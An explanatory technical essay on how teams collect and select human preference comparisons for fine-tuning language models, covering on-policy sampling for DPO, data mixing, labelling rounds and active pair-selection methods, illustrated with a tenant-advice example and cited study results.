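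Alignment potential and preference variance both require a reward model, which usually means that someone has already paid for comparisons. The reward model can be small. Guo and colleagues found that high-variance prompts gave better results than low-variance ones even with a 1-billion-parameter reward model. But the model has to suit the team's subject and language, because one that can't distinguish good Swahili answers from bad ones can't identify the Swahili prompts worth labelling.

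## On-policy sampling: judging the model's own current responses

The responses in an existing preference dataset were usually written by other models. A team can instead have the model it is training write new responses and pay people to compare them. The labels then concern answers the model itself gives, so the model may learn more from each label.

### Who writes the responses, and when

Data is on-policy if the responses come from the model in training, in its current or a recent state, and off-policy otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that chooses the outputs. An offline method trains on a dataset completed before training began, while an online method adds new responses and labels as the model changes. In periodic collection, a team labels one batch, trains on it, samples a new batch from the updated model and repeats. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence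 of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes such methods as only partially online, because data arrives in batches.

An offline dataset can start on-policy and become off-policy during training. Suppose a team has its SFT model write 4,000 responses, has people compare them in 2,000 pairs, and then runs DPO. The first updates use the model's own current answers. By the last updates, the model may answer quite differently, so the remaining pairs would no longer be on-policy. A public dataset is off-policy from the start for almost every model. Online data can also be off-policy if it comes from a version of the model that is many updates old.

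*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies two causes of the mismatch. The dataset's responses may come from a different model, and training gradually changes the model itself. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's responses before DPO reduces the initial mismatch but not the mismatch that develops during training.

### Three answers to one question

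Suppose a tenant asks a model whether a landlord can keep the deposit for ordinary carpet wear, and the correct answer is no. The model gives the right answer 29% of the time, a confident wrong answer 70% of the time and a rude refusal 1% of the time. People prefer the right answer to the wrong one, and the wrong one to the refusal.

In a simplified version of DPO, one update multiplies the chosen response's probability by e (about 2.7), divides the rejected response's probability by e, and then rescales the probabilities of all three responses to add up to 100%.

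| Label | Right answer | Wrong answer | Rude refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Wrong beats rude | 13% | 87% | 0.2% |
| Right beats rude | 53% | 47% | 0.2% |
| Right beats wrong | 75% | 24% | 0.9% |

All three labels are truthful, but the first, "wrong beats rude", makes the model worse. It favors the model's usual error over a response the model almost never gives, and it gives no information about the choice between right and wrong. "Right beats rude" helps because the chosen response is good. "Right beats wrong" helps most because it also makes the frequent error less likely.

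If the model writes both responses in a pair, 41% of pairs will contain one right and one wrong answer, and only 2% will contain exactly one refusal. The other 57% will contain the same answer twice, so sampling from the model also produces many pairs it can't learn from.

### When both responses are improbable

For one pair, DPO changes the model's parameters in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

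where m is the pair's implicit margin and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. Because m starts at 0, the weight σ(−m) starts at 0.5 for every pair, however improbable its responses are. DPO therefore spends a full-strength update on responses the model never gives. In the tenant example, suppose there are two rude refusals, each with a probability of 0.5%, and a label says that one is better. The same update raises it to 1.4% and lowers the other to 0.2%. The wrong answer stays at 70% and the right one at 29%.

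The weight can also fall too early. *P²-DPO* (2026) argues that the gradient vanishes when the reference model gives the chosen response almost no probability, because the ratio π/π₀ then grows without limit. This can happen only after training has moved π away from π₀. Suppose a chosen response starts out 10⁴⁰ times less probable than the model's typical answers, and training makes it 10²⁰ times more probable while the rejected response's probability stays the same. With β at 0.1, the margin is 4.6 and the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.01. The pair now has little effect on training, although the chosen response is still 10²⁰ times less probable than a typical answer.

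In a real model, all responses depend on the same parameters, so an update also affects answers outside the pair. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on pairs from the AlpacaFarm benchmark and found that DPO made both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely. In a simpler artificial problem, the lost probability moved to responses outside the dataset, which nobody had judged. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, whose pairs often contrast a strong model's answer with a weaker one's, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

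### The comparisons of 2024

Guo and colleagues tested online DPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. At every step, the model wrote two responses, a large PaLM 2 model chose the better one, and DPO updated the small model. Offline DPO used existing human preferences instead. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries 63.7% of the time and the offline model's 7.7%, and rated the rest as ties. On helpfulness, they preferred the online model 58.6% of the time and the offline model 20.2%.

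The online version had a different annotator as well as fresh responses, and the annotator mattered a lot. With a PaLM 2 judge as small as the model being trained, online DPO won only 35.8% of comparisons with offline DPO, as rated by Gemini Pro, so fresh responses didn't make up for weaker labels. With the large judge, it won 82.1%. The method also used far more labels than a small team could buy. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in behavior only after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples.

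Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline methods starting from the same preference pairs, which a large "golden" preference model had labelled in place of people. The offline method trained on the pairs directly. The online method used them to train a smaller preference model, which then judged new responses from the language model as it trained. The online method reached higher peak performance on all four datasets and performed better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. So a team can do on-policy training with a fixed set of labels, but it needs a preference model that judges new responses well. The one in this study became less accurate as the responses moved away from its training data.

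The team then looked for the cause by saving all the data from an online run, shuffling it and training a new model on it offline. This model had seen the same responses, but on three of the four datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, from Chatbot Arena, it came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that slightly old data is still useful.

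Tajwar and colleagues found that the benefit of sampling from the current model depends on how often the starting model already writes good responses. They created one task that rewarded very short responses, which the starting model seldom wrote, and another that rewarded responses of about average length. On the first task, frequent small batches from the current model worked better than large batches that became outdated before training had used them. On the second, it hardly mattered how recent the samples were. Training more than once on the same samples did less damage than using outdated batches. Two updates per sample improved one method, and eight did not harm PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the influence of outdated samples. A team that has paid for a round of labels can therefore probably train on them a few times before it needs more.

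### Models that learn more from other models' responses

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, report the strongest controlled results for both sides. They trained three models for two rounds of DPO. The "static" pairs used responses from UltraFeedback, and the "own" pairs used responses from the model in training. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs, so annotator quality was the same. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

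| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Static | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Static, then static | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Static, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then static | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 scored almost 17 points higher after two rounds of training on its own responses than after two rounds on static pairs. In the first round, Zephyr gained more from static pairs, which raised its win rate by 12.7 points, than from its own responses, which raised it by 5.6. After a round on static pairs, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more static pairs. Phi-2, the weakest of the three models, got worse after one round on its own responses.

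Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and a stronger one then needs high-quality responses close to its own. To separate the effect of quality from that of source, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3. These added only 5.4 points in the first round, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did, and 8.6 points in the second, less than Zephyr's own. Part of Zephyr's early gain from static pairs may come from learning to write fuller answers, since the average length of its answers more than doubled.

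*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar division. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had only been through SFT learned more from response pairs generated by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through their developers' full alignment training, did better with their own responses.

A stronger model can also write demonstrations. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, 2024) found that SFT on GPT-4's answers beat existing methods that combined SFT on a weaker model's answers with feedback from a stronger one. A good baseline for on-policy training therefore includes SFT on the best answers the team can get.

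Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show why good responses from elsewhere can help. They kept the rejected responses at the lowest quality and improved the chosen ones in four steps, which raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best chosen responses and varied the rejected ones, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. In the tenant example, preferring a right answer to a rude one similarly works much better than preferring a wrong answer to a rude one.

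Tang and colleagues seem to contradict this. They trained offline on pairs of responses from a highly trained model, and the result was only slightly better than the SFT model. But both responses in those pairs were good, so there was less to learn from the difference, and both were far from what the SFT model would write. Making the two responses more different didn't fix the problem, but taking at least one of them from the SFT model helped. A strong response is therefore most likely to be useful if the model can already almost produce it, or if it is paired with one of the model's own mistakes.

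A team can test whether to train on its model's own responses or on a static dataset. Sun and colleagues take two responses from each source for the same prompt, and a judge compares each model response with each dataset response. If the model's responses win more than half of the comparisons, they train on the model's responses, and otherwise on the static pairs. At the start, Llama-3's responses won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, and the rule picked the better data for all three. After Zephyr had trained for a round on its own responses, the rule chose them again because they won 58%, but static pairs would have helped more.

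With human judges, 100 such comparisons on different prompts give a standard error of about 5 points, which is enough to identify a model like Phi-2 but barely enough to identify one like Zephyr.

### Mixing old and new pairs

Because each source has advantages, some teams combine them. Pan and colleagues replaced part of an UltraFeedback dataset with pairs in which the rejected response came from the model itself.

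| Chosen responses | No on-policy pairs | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Low quality | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

Adding the model's own errors as a tenth of the data raised scores by almost five points when the chosen responses were good and by about two when they were poor. Doubling that share brought no further gain. For a team with 2,000 pairs, this would mean adding about 200 such errors. With good chosen responses, however, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by about two points.

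*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) argues that on-policy data helps mainly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and makes little difference to open-ended requests such as creative writing. It recommends mixing on-policy and off-policy data. Pan and colleagues' results fit this pattern poorly, since on-policy pairs added 4.9 points on general chat and only 1.4 on school mathematics. However, their mixtures contained few on-policy pairs, and the chat score depends on a machine judge.

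Mixing works less well when the chosen answers are fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current model. Pan and colleagues prove that with a small β this setup is close to ordinary SFT on the chosen answers. In their tests, it scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for SFT, and 19.0% on another dataset, compared with 18.7% for SFT. A team with a fixed set of excellent answers can therefore get most of the benefit with SFT.

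Another option is to reweight the old pairs. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes weighted preference optimization (WPO), a 2024 method that multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that is higher when the current model is more likely to give those responses. WPO needs no new labels, but it can't supply missing comparisons. If only 200 of 2,000 old pairs resemble the model's current answers, the team is effectively training on little more than those 200.

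### How many rounds to plan

Guo and colleagues collected labels at every step, which is impractical with human annotators. In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the benefit remains with fewer rounds of labeling. They divided a fixed total of about 10,000 comparisons into one or more rounds, each using responses from the latest model. The win rates below are against human-written reference texts.

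| Rounds | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One (offline DPO) | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Two | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| New labels at every step | 89.5% | 93.5% |

On these figures, splitting the same budget into two rounds brought 47% of the possible gain on summaries and 61% on helpfulness.

BPO also changes the reference model, penalizing distance from the latest model that wrote responses, while ordinary DPO penalizes distance from the SFT model. With fresh labels at every step but a fixed reference, DPO reached a 77.2% win rate on summaries, lower than BPO with two rounds. The moving reference therefore probably explains a good part of the gain on that task. The model had only 2 billion parameters. The same reward model provided both the training labels and the final win rates, so some of the improvement may be specific to that reward model.

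The evidence supports planning two rounds, and a third if annotators are easy to call back. Xu and colleagues found that more frequent collection kept improving results, but none of these studies tested many rounds with few human labels. A team should also keep the model from the previous round in case training makes it worse. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, Llama-3's win rate fell to 12.7% after a static round followed by one on its own responses, about half its win rate before any training.

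### What happens to old labels

On-policy labels become less valuable each time a team changes its model. *StalePO* (2026) describes the problem in machine translation, where professional translators correct a system's output and the corrections serve as preferred responses. A service that handles millions of text segments a month can't pay for new corrections whenever it replaces the system. The old corrections stay close to the old system's wording, so a newer system's translations may already be better than them in most respects.

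The paper defines a dataset as stale if, for a non-negligible share of examples, the preferred response is better than the current model's output on only a few dimensions of quality and worse on the rest. In translation, for instance, an old correction might use the client's preferred terms but read less naturally than the current model's translation. Training the model to imitate that correction would improve its terminology but make its style worse. The ranking of the old pair still contains useful information about terminology, which *StalePO* is designed to learn without imitating either response.

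Periodic collection also makes scheduling harder. If a comparison takes three minutes, 2,000 comparisons take 100 hours, or a week for five people working 20 hours each. With two rounds, those people work for half a week, wait while the team trains the model and samples new responses, and then return. Training may take only an hour, as in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, but checking the new model and finding the same annotators again can take much longer. Lambert describes data vendors that deliver weekly, and each delivery could serve as a round if the contract lets the team send new responses each week.

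Some teams avoid the wait by using a model as the judge. In *SVSR* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, the current model writes new candidates at scheduled intervals, and a stronger model picks a winner and a loser.

A team can reuse a public preference dataset without paying for new labels, but the data is off-policy for every new model. Its value for DPO depends on the starting model. Zephyr gained 12.7 points from training on UltraFeedback's responses, while Llama-3 gained 3.1 and then only 0.1 from a second round. Sun and colleagues had relabelled the pairs, so these gains measure the value of the responses rather than of the original labels. A team can also use a public dataset to train a reward model that judges its own model's responses, as in Tang and colleagues' online method. It should first compare the reward model's judgments with a few hundred human judgments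 of those responses, because the public data may not contain similar ones.

### When the samples are all bad or all alike

When both answers in a pair are bad, labeling one as better gives the model no example of a good answer. If the model gives a good answer to a prompt 1% of the time, only about 20 of 1,000 pairs will include one. Sampling 16 responses per prompt raises the chance of at least one good answer to 15%, but a person or program then has to find it. In most of the other pairs, training moves probability from one bad answer to another. This may be why Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own responses. Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model that Sun and colleagues tested, also lost 0.6 points in its first round of training on its own responses but gained 1.8 from static pairs.

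Such a model first needs demonstrations or good responses from elsewhere. Zephyr reached 33.3% when trained on static pairs and then on its own responses, and 19.2% with two rounds of its own responses. A small team could spend the first part of its budget on written answers, then check whether the model sometimes gets the target prompts right before paying for comparisons.

The opposite problem arises when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Pan and colleagues show that, if chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the model that minimizes the DPO loss gives each response a probability proportional to

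π₀(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If the two distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the best solution is the reference model itself. The team has paid for labels that, on average, change nothing. If the repeated answer is good, the prompt needs no more labels. If it is bad, the team can sample with more randomness, or have a person or a stronger model write an alternative to compare with it.

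## What makes a comparison informative

A team that samples answers from its own model still has to decide which ones people should compare. Sixteen answers to one prompt form 120 pairs, and the team may have money to label only one. Active selection scores the unlabeled pairs and sends the highest-scoring ones to annotators. The best pair depends on what the team wants to learn from the label.

### Information as a reduction in uncertainty

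Many reward functions may fit the labels a team has collected so far, and each new label makes some of them less plausible. The information in a label is how much the team can expect it to reduce uncertainty about the reward function.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If A beats B with probability p, the entropy of the label is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the outcome becomes certain. If several equally plausible reward models each predict a probability p, then

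information = H(average p) − average H(p)

The first term is how unpredictable the label is overall. The second is how unpredictable it would remain, on average, if the team knew which reward model was right. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the reward function. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) uses it to choose pairs of model answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same rule to a robot that asks people to compare two movements. When the robot already knows how much people care about some features of a movement, the rule automatically favors pairs that differ in the others.

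Suppose the charity that is training a model to advise tenants has four equally plausible reward models. It is considering three pairs:

- In the greeting pair, both answers are correct, and one begins with "Hi" and the other with "Hello".
- In the boiler pair, answer A tells a tenant with a broken boiler to write to the landlord first, and answer B says to call the council first.
- In the refusal pair, answer A is clear and correct, and answer B is a rude refusal.

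| | Greeting pair | Boiler pair | Refusal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability that A wins | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.97, 0.92 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0.35 bits |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0007 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.40 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Average predicted reward gap | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

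If an annotator picks A in the boiler pair, the reward models that predicted A become more plausible. By Bayes' rule, their weights change from 25% each to 45%, 5%, 40% and 10%. The entropy of the weights falls from 2 bits to 1.6, which is the 0.40-bit reduction in the table. The predicted probability that A wins rises from 50% to 75%. A label on the greeting pair would leave all four weights at 25%.

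### Lack of data and differences in taste

The boiler pair is uncertain because the charity lacks data. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more labels reduce it. The greeting pair is uncertain because people's tastes differ, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. About half of people will prefer "Hi", no matter how many the charity asks.

The entropy of the average prediction can't distinguish these cases, so it ranks the two pairs equally. It is still useful to a team with only one reward model, which can't measure disagreement between models, and it works best where annotators seldom differ, such as on checkable facts. Variance and mutual information both rank the boiler pair higher and suit a team that wants to learn the reward. They can rank other pairs differently, because mutual information gives more weight to disagreement near certainty. Two models that predict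 0.5 and 0.7 have a higher variance than two that predict 0.8 and 0.98, but less than half the mutual information. A rule that favors a large quality gap ranks the refusal pair higher, though its label is easy to predict, because the rule is meant to find clear training examples.

All these scores depend on the reward models. Four models trained without any relevant labels may all predict 0.5 simply because they lack the data, and their agreement would then look like a difference in taste among annotators.

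Some apparent differences in taste can also be predicted from who is judging. If tenants always prefer one answer and landlords the other, a reward model without the annotator's group as an input will predict an even split, however many labels it is trained on. A model with that input could learn both preferences quickly. Liu and colleagues therefore treat whose preferences to estimate as a question to settle before choosing which pairs to label.

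Annotators also differ in reliability. Liu and colleagues describe models in which annotator j prefers A with probability σ(bⱼ · [r(A) − r(B)]), where a higher bⱼ means the choices follow the reward more closely. With a reward difference of 1.5, an annotator with b = 1 picks the better answer 82% of the time and one with b = 0.2 picks it 57% of the time. If the team knows both values of b, a label's information about the reward difference is proportional to b² · p(1 − p), so one label from the reliable annotator gives about as much information as 15 from the other. Some methods therefore choose the annotator and the pair together.

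### Three goals for one prompt

The boiler question can show why the goal matters. Suppose the model also writes answer C, which tells the tenant to stop paying rent immediately, and answer D, which tells the tenant to take the boiler apart. All four reward models score C and D far below A and B, but their predictions differ on which of the two is worse. The four predicted probabilities that C beats D are 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05.

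To learn the reward, the charity should compare C with D, because the variance is 0.20 for that pair and 0.125 for A and B. RLHF needs a reward model that can rank bad answers too, since the language model may write many of them early in training.

If the goal is to find the best response, the method should compare A with B. Comparing C with D would waste a label, because neither could be the best. This goal suits a service that generates several answers and shows the user only the highest-scoring one.

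The team could compare A with C to train the model directly, which gives DPO a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one. But the reward models can already predict this label, so paying a person for it may not be worthwhile unless the team suspects the reward models are confidently wrong.

### Obtaining several reward models

Training several full-size reward models takes a lot of compute. Melo and colleagues instead keep one language model unchanged, save its internal representations of the prompts and answers, and train several small networks on them. Each network starts from different random parameters, so they can make different predictions where labels are scarce.

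*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses an epistemic neural network, a reward model with an extra input z. Each value of z gives a different plausible reward function, r(x, y | z), so running the network with many values works like an ensemble. During training, a penalty keeps the parameters close to their random starting values so that the functions don't all become the same.

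Asghari and colleagues later built an ensemble of 100 members, each of which adds the outputs of two small networks. One network learns from the labels, while the other keeps its random starting parameters. The trained network can compensate for the random one where there are many labels, so the members' outputs converge, but where there are few, the random networks keep those outputs different. The whole ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters.

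Both teams use a rule called infomax, which sends annotators the pair of candidate answers whose predictions have the highest variance across the ensemble.

Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

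### Avoiding duplicates in a batch

Annotators usually receive many pairs at once, so scoring each pair separately can select redundant ones. If the charity's pool contains 50 versions of the boiler question, each may score about 0.40 bits. But two labels on the same pair provide 0.62 bits in total, not the 0.81 that adding their separate scores would suggest, because the second label partly repeats the first. Sending the 50 highest-scoring pairs could therefore fill most of the batch with one question. Melo and colleagues think this is one reason an earlier attempt at Bayesian selection didn't beat random choice.

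Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for prompt diversity:

score = information + w · [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d]

D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its k-th nearest neighbor among all the prompts, so it is large for unusual prompts. The number of already selected prompts within that neighborhood is n(x), and d is the number of dimensions in the embeddings. The digamma function ψ rises slowly, much like a logarithm, and w sets how much diversity counts. The method has four steps:

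1. Compute an embedding for every prompt and the distances between them.
2. Train the ensemble on the existing labels and calculate the information for every unlabelled pair.
3. Select the pair with the highest score, update n(x) for nearby prompts, and repeat until the batch is full.
4. Collect the labels and return to step 2.

The information scores stay fixed while the batch fills. Only the neighbor counts need updating, which takes little computation. After the first boiler question enters the batch, the other boiler questions score slightly lower overall, and an equally uncertain question about deposits can move ahead of them.

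### Spreading labels with D-optimal design

Optimal experimental design, an older branch of statistics, offers another way to avoid redundant labels. It usually assumes a linear reward, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of features of the answer and η contains the weights that the labels must reveal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison adds the following matrix to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights:

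p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

Here Δφ is the difference between the two answers' features. The factor p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when the answers are evenly matched, and is only 0.06 for the refusal pair. The greeting pair is evenly matched, but its answers have nearly the same features, so it also adds little information.

D-optimal design chooses the set of comparisons that maximizes the log determinant of the summed matrix, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and tone, and each comparison adds 0.25 to the information about one of them. With ten labels, k of them on accuracy, the determinant is 0.25k · 0.25(10 − k). It is 1.56 for an even split, 0.56 for nine and one, and zero if all ten are on accuracy, because the tone weight is then unknown.

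Because p depends on the weights the team is trying to learn, the team doesn't know p in advance and has to use its current estimate. Liu and colleagues caution that researchers haven't fully studied how good this approximation is when the reward model is a deep network.

### Learning who wins

D-optimal design is meant to estimate all the weights precisely, but a team may only need to know which answer in each pair is better. Suppose the reward for answer A minus the reward for answer B is probably between 0.8 and 4.8 in one pair, and between −0.5 and 1.1 in another. The first estimate is much less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so A is probably better. The second range includes zero, so either answer could be better.

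*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proposes choosing the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, defined as half the width of the interval minus the absolute value of the estimated difference. In the example, this is 2.0 − 2.8 = −0.8 for the pair with the wide interval and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for the pair with the narrow one, so the rule selects the pair with the narrow interval.

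They prove how many labels this can save in a simple case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small reward difference ε and the others have a difference of 1. A rule that reduces the widest interval needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

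They also prove a more general result for a second, more complicated algorithm. With high probability, the algorithm identifies the better answer in every pair, and the main term in the number of labels it needs is close to the theoretical minimum. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features, the set of pairs is fixed and no pair is exactly tied. The algorithm must also collect a second set of labels for the comparisons it selected, because the proof requires that the pairs in the final dataset be chosen without using that dataset's labels.

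Determining which of two similar answers people prefer can be expensive. A reward difference of 0.1 means 52.5% of people prefer the better answer. To distinguish this from an even split by two standard errors, a team would need about 1,600 labels for that pair. It would usually do better to accept the near-tie and spend the money elsewhere.

### Finding the best response

Double Thompson sampling concentrates on answers that might be the best. It draws one reward model at random from the ensemble and takes the answer that model scores highest, then draws another model and does the same. If both draws give the same answer, the method redraws the second model, and after a set number of failures it picks the second answer at random. For the boiler question, two of the four reward models score A highest and two score B highest, so the method will nearly always compare A with B.

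Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax may keep refining the score of an answer that earlier labels have shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling rarely does this, because it selects only answers that some plausible reward function ranks first, except when it falls back on a random opponent.

Melikidze and colleagues also test a more cautious rule called MaxMinLCB. It picks the answer with the best worst-case chance of beating any other, then pairs it with the opponent most likely to beat it in that worst case. Both methods have no-regret guarantees, meaning their average shortfall from the best choice approaches zero over enough rounds. The guarantees cover the choice of answers but not the fine-tuning that follows.

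### Selecting pairs for DPO

A method can also select pairs according to how they will change the language model. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, use the model's own probabilities in two stages:

1. Draw a large random set of prompts and estimate the entropy of the model's responses to each. The estimate samples several responses and averages −log π(y|x).
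2. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy and generate two responses to each.
3. Calculate the gap between the two DPO rewards and send the pairs with the largest gaps for labelling.
4. Reset the model to its original parameters, train it on all the labels collected so far, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The entropy stage is meant to find prompts that the model could answer in many ways. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so it tends to favor prompts with long answers. High entropy can also reflect different wordings of the same advice.

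The gap stage selects pairs with a large gap, where the model is confident about the winner. Muldrew and colleagues want to find pairs on which it is confidently wrong, because these produce large DPO updates. A wrong prediction at a gap of 3 gives the update a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.05 for a right one and 0.5 for a pair with no gap. Judged by this weight alone, large-gap pairs produce stronger updates on average than pairs with no gap only if the model is wrong about them more than half the time. In the first round, the model is still identical to its reference, so every gap is zero and only entropy affects the selection.

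Papers describe different versions of this rule, so it helps to check which one a paper refers to. *CoAct* (2026) describes it as selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty, the opposite of the original. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a two-stage rule based on the original against random selection.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, select pairs by their gradients. For each pair, the method computes the gradient of each response's DPO reward and takes the difference g between the two. The score is

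√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

where V is the sum of g gᵀ over the pairs selected so far. A pair scores high if it would change the model in a direction that earlier pairs haven't covered. Suppose V starts at 1 in every direction and the team has selected nine pairs whose gradient differences all have length 1 and point the same way. Another such pair would score 1/√10, or 0.32, and one in a new direction would score 1.

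ActiveDPO uses periodic collection. In each round, it selects a batch one pair at a time from the current model's new responses, updating V after each choice. To save memory, it uses gradients for only a small set of added parameters and compresses them to a few thousand numbers, such as 8,192. It also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients and the score would otherwise favor short answers.

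This is closely related to D-optimal design, since each step selects the pair that most increases the determinant of V. But the score leaves out p(1 − p), so it can select a pair such as the refusal pair, whose winner is already obvious. By the supporting theorem, the error in a predicted reward difference is, with high probability, at most a multiple of the score plus a small extra term. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a very wide, fully connected neural network. Language models have a different structure, and the paper argues separately that the conclusion extends to them.

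### Looking for a large quality gap

Melikidze and colleagues introduce two rules for finding clear training examples. Both build on the idea that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. One rule, double reversed Thompson sampling, draws two reward functions and pairs the highest-scoring response under one with the lowest-scoring response under the other. For the boiler question, it would compare A or B with C or D.

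The second rule, DeltaUCB, selects the pair in which one answer could plausibly be better by the largest amount. A simplified version adds a chosen number of standard deviations to each pair's average reward gap. Raising that number makes the rule more optimistic, so it favors uncertain pairs more. In the three-pair example, it selects the refusal pair if the number is below about two and the boiler pair if it is higher.

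A simpler way to create large gaps is to generate N answers, have a person or program pick the best, and pair it with a random one from the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that a higher N increases the reward differences the model learns, which makes the ranking easier to recover from few examples. But the winners increasingly come from the same small group of excellent answers, so the data contain fewer comparisons between mediocre ones. The paper recommends a high N when labels are scarce and a low N when they are plentiful.

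This advice treats choosing the best of N as a single label. A knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons; the figure of about log₂ N that Pukdee and colleagues give is the number of rounds. Eight answers take seven comparisons over three rounds, so a team that pays for each comparison would pay for seven to get one training pair, unless annotators can pick the best of eight at a glance, as they might with images.

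### Which errors affect the trained model

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a selection rule from the quality of the model after DPO. The team generates several answers to each prompt and chooses all the pairs before collecting any labels, which suits a project that can hire annotators only once. With n labels, the trained model's shortfall from the best achievable model is at most a constant times

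(1/n) · trace( I · Σ⁻¹ )

The matrix Σ measures how much information the selected pairs give about each direction in the model's parameters, and I measures how strongly each direction affects the model's responses. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other method of training on those labels could do much better.

To apply the rule to the earlier example with two features, suppose an error in the accuracy weight harms the model nine times as much as an equal error in the tone weight. If a share s of the labels concerns accuracy, the trace is proportional to 9/s + 1/(1 − s). The D-optimal even split gives 20. Using three quarters of the labels for accuracy gives 16, the lowest possible value. By this measure, the even split would need 25% more labels to do as well.

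The theorem allows nonlinear rewards but assumes Bradley–Terry labels, answers that differ enough to reveal every relevant parameter, and a model that can represent the best solution. The upper bound applies only above a minimum number of labels, and that minimum grows with the number of parameters, so the bound offers little assurance to a team training a full-size language model with a few hundred labels. The ideal selection depends on the parameters of the best model, which nobody knows in advance, but Han and colleagues prove that the starting model's parameters are a good substitute if the two models are close enough.

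### When the current best estimate is enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a team can learn efficiently without measuring uncertainty. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current model and one from the original reference model. After someone labels the pair, the algorithm re-estimates people's preferences and switches to the model that would be best if the estimate were correct. Researchers call this greedy because it never chooses a response just to learn more about it.

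The proof bounds regret, the total shortfall from the best model over T rounds. Regret grows no faster than log T, while the best earlier result for such a general preference model allowed it to grow with √T. Going from 1,000 rounds to 1 million doubles log T but multiplies √T by about 32. The result doesn't require Bradley–Terry preferences, though it assumes the true preferences are among the possibilities the algorithm considers.

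Greedy sampling works here because of the KL penalty in RLHF. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight τ, the best model gives every response a probability within a factor of e^(1/τ) of its probability under the reference model. Sampling from the reference therefore keeps providing information about every response the best model might give.

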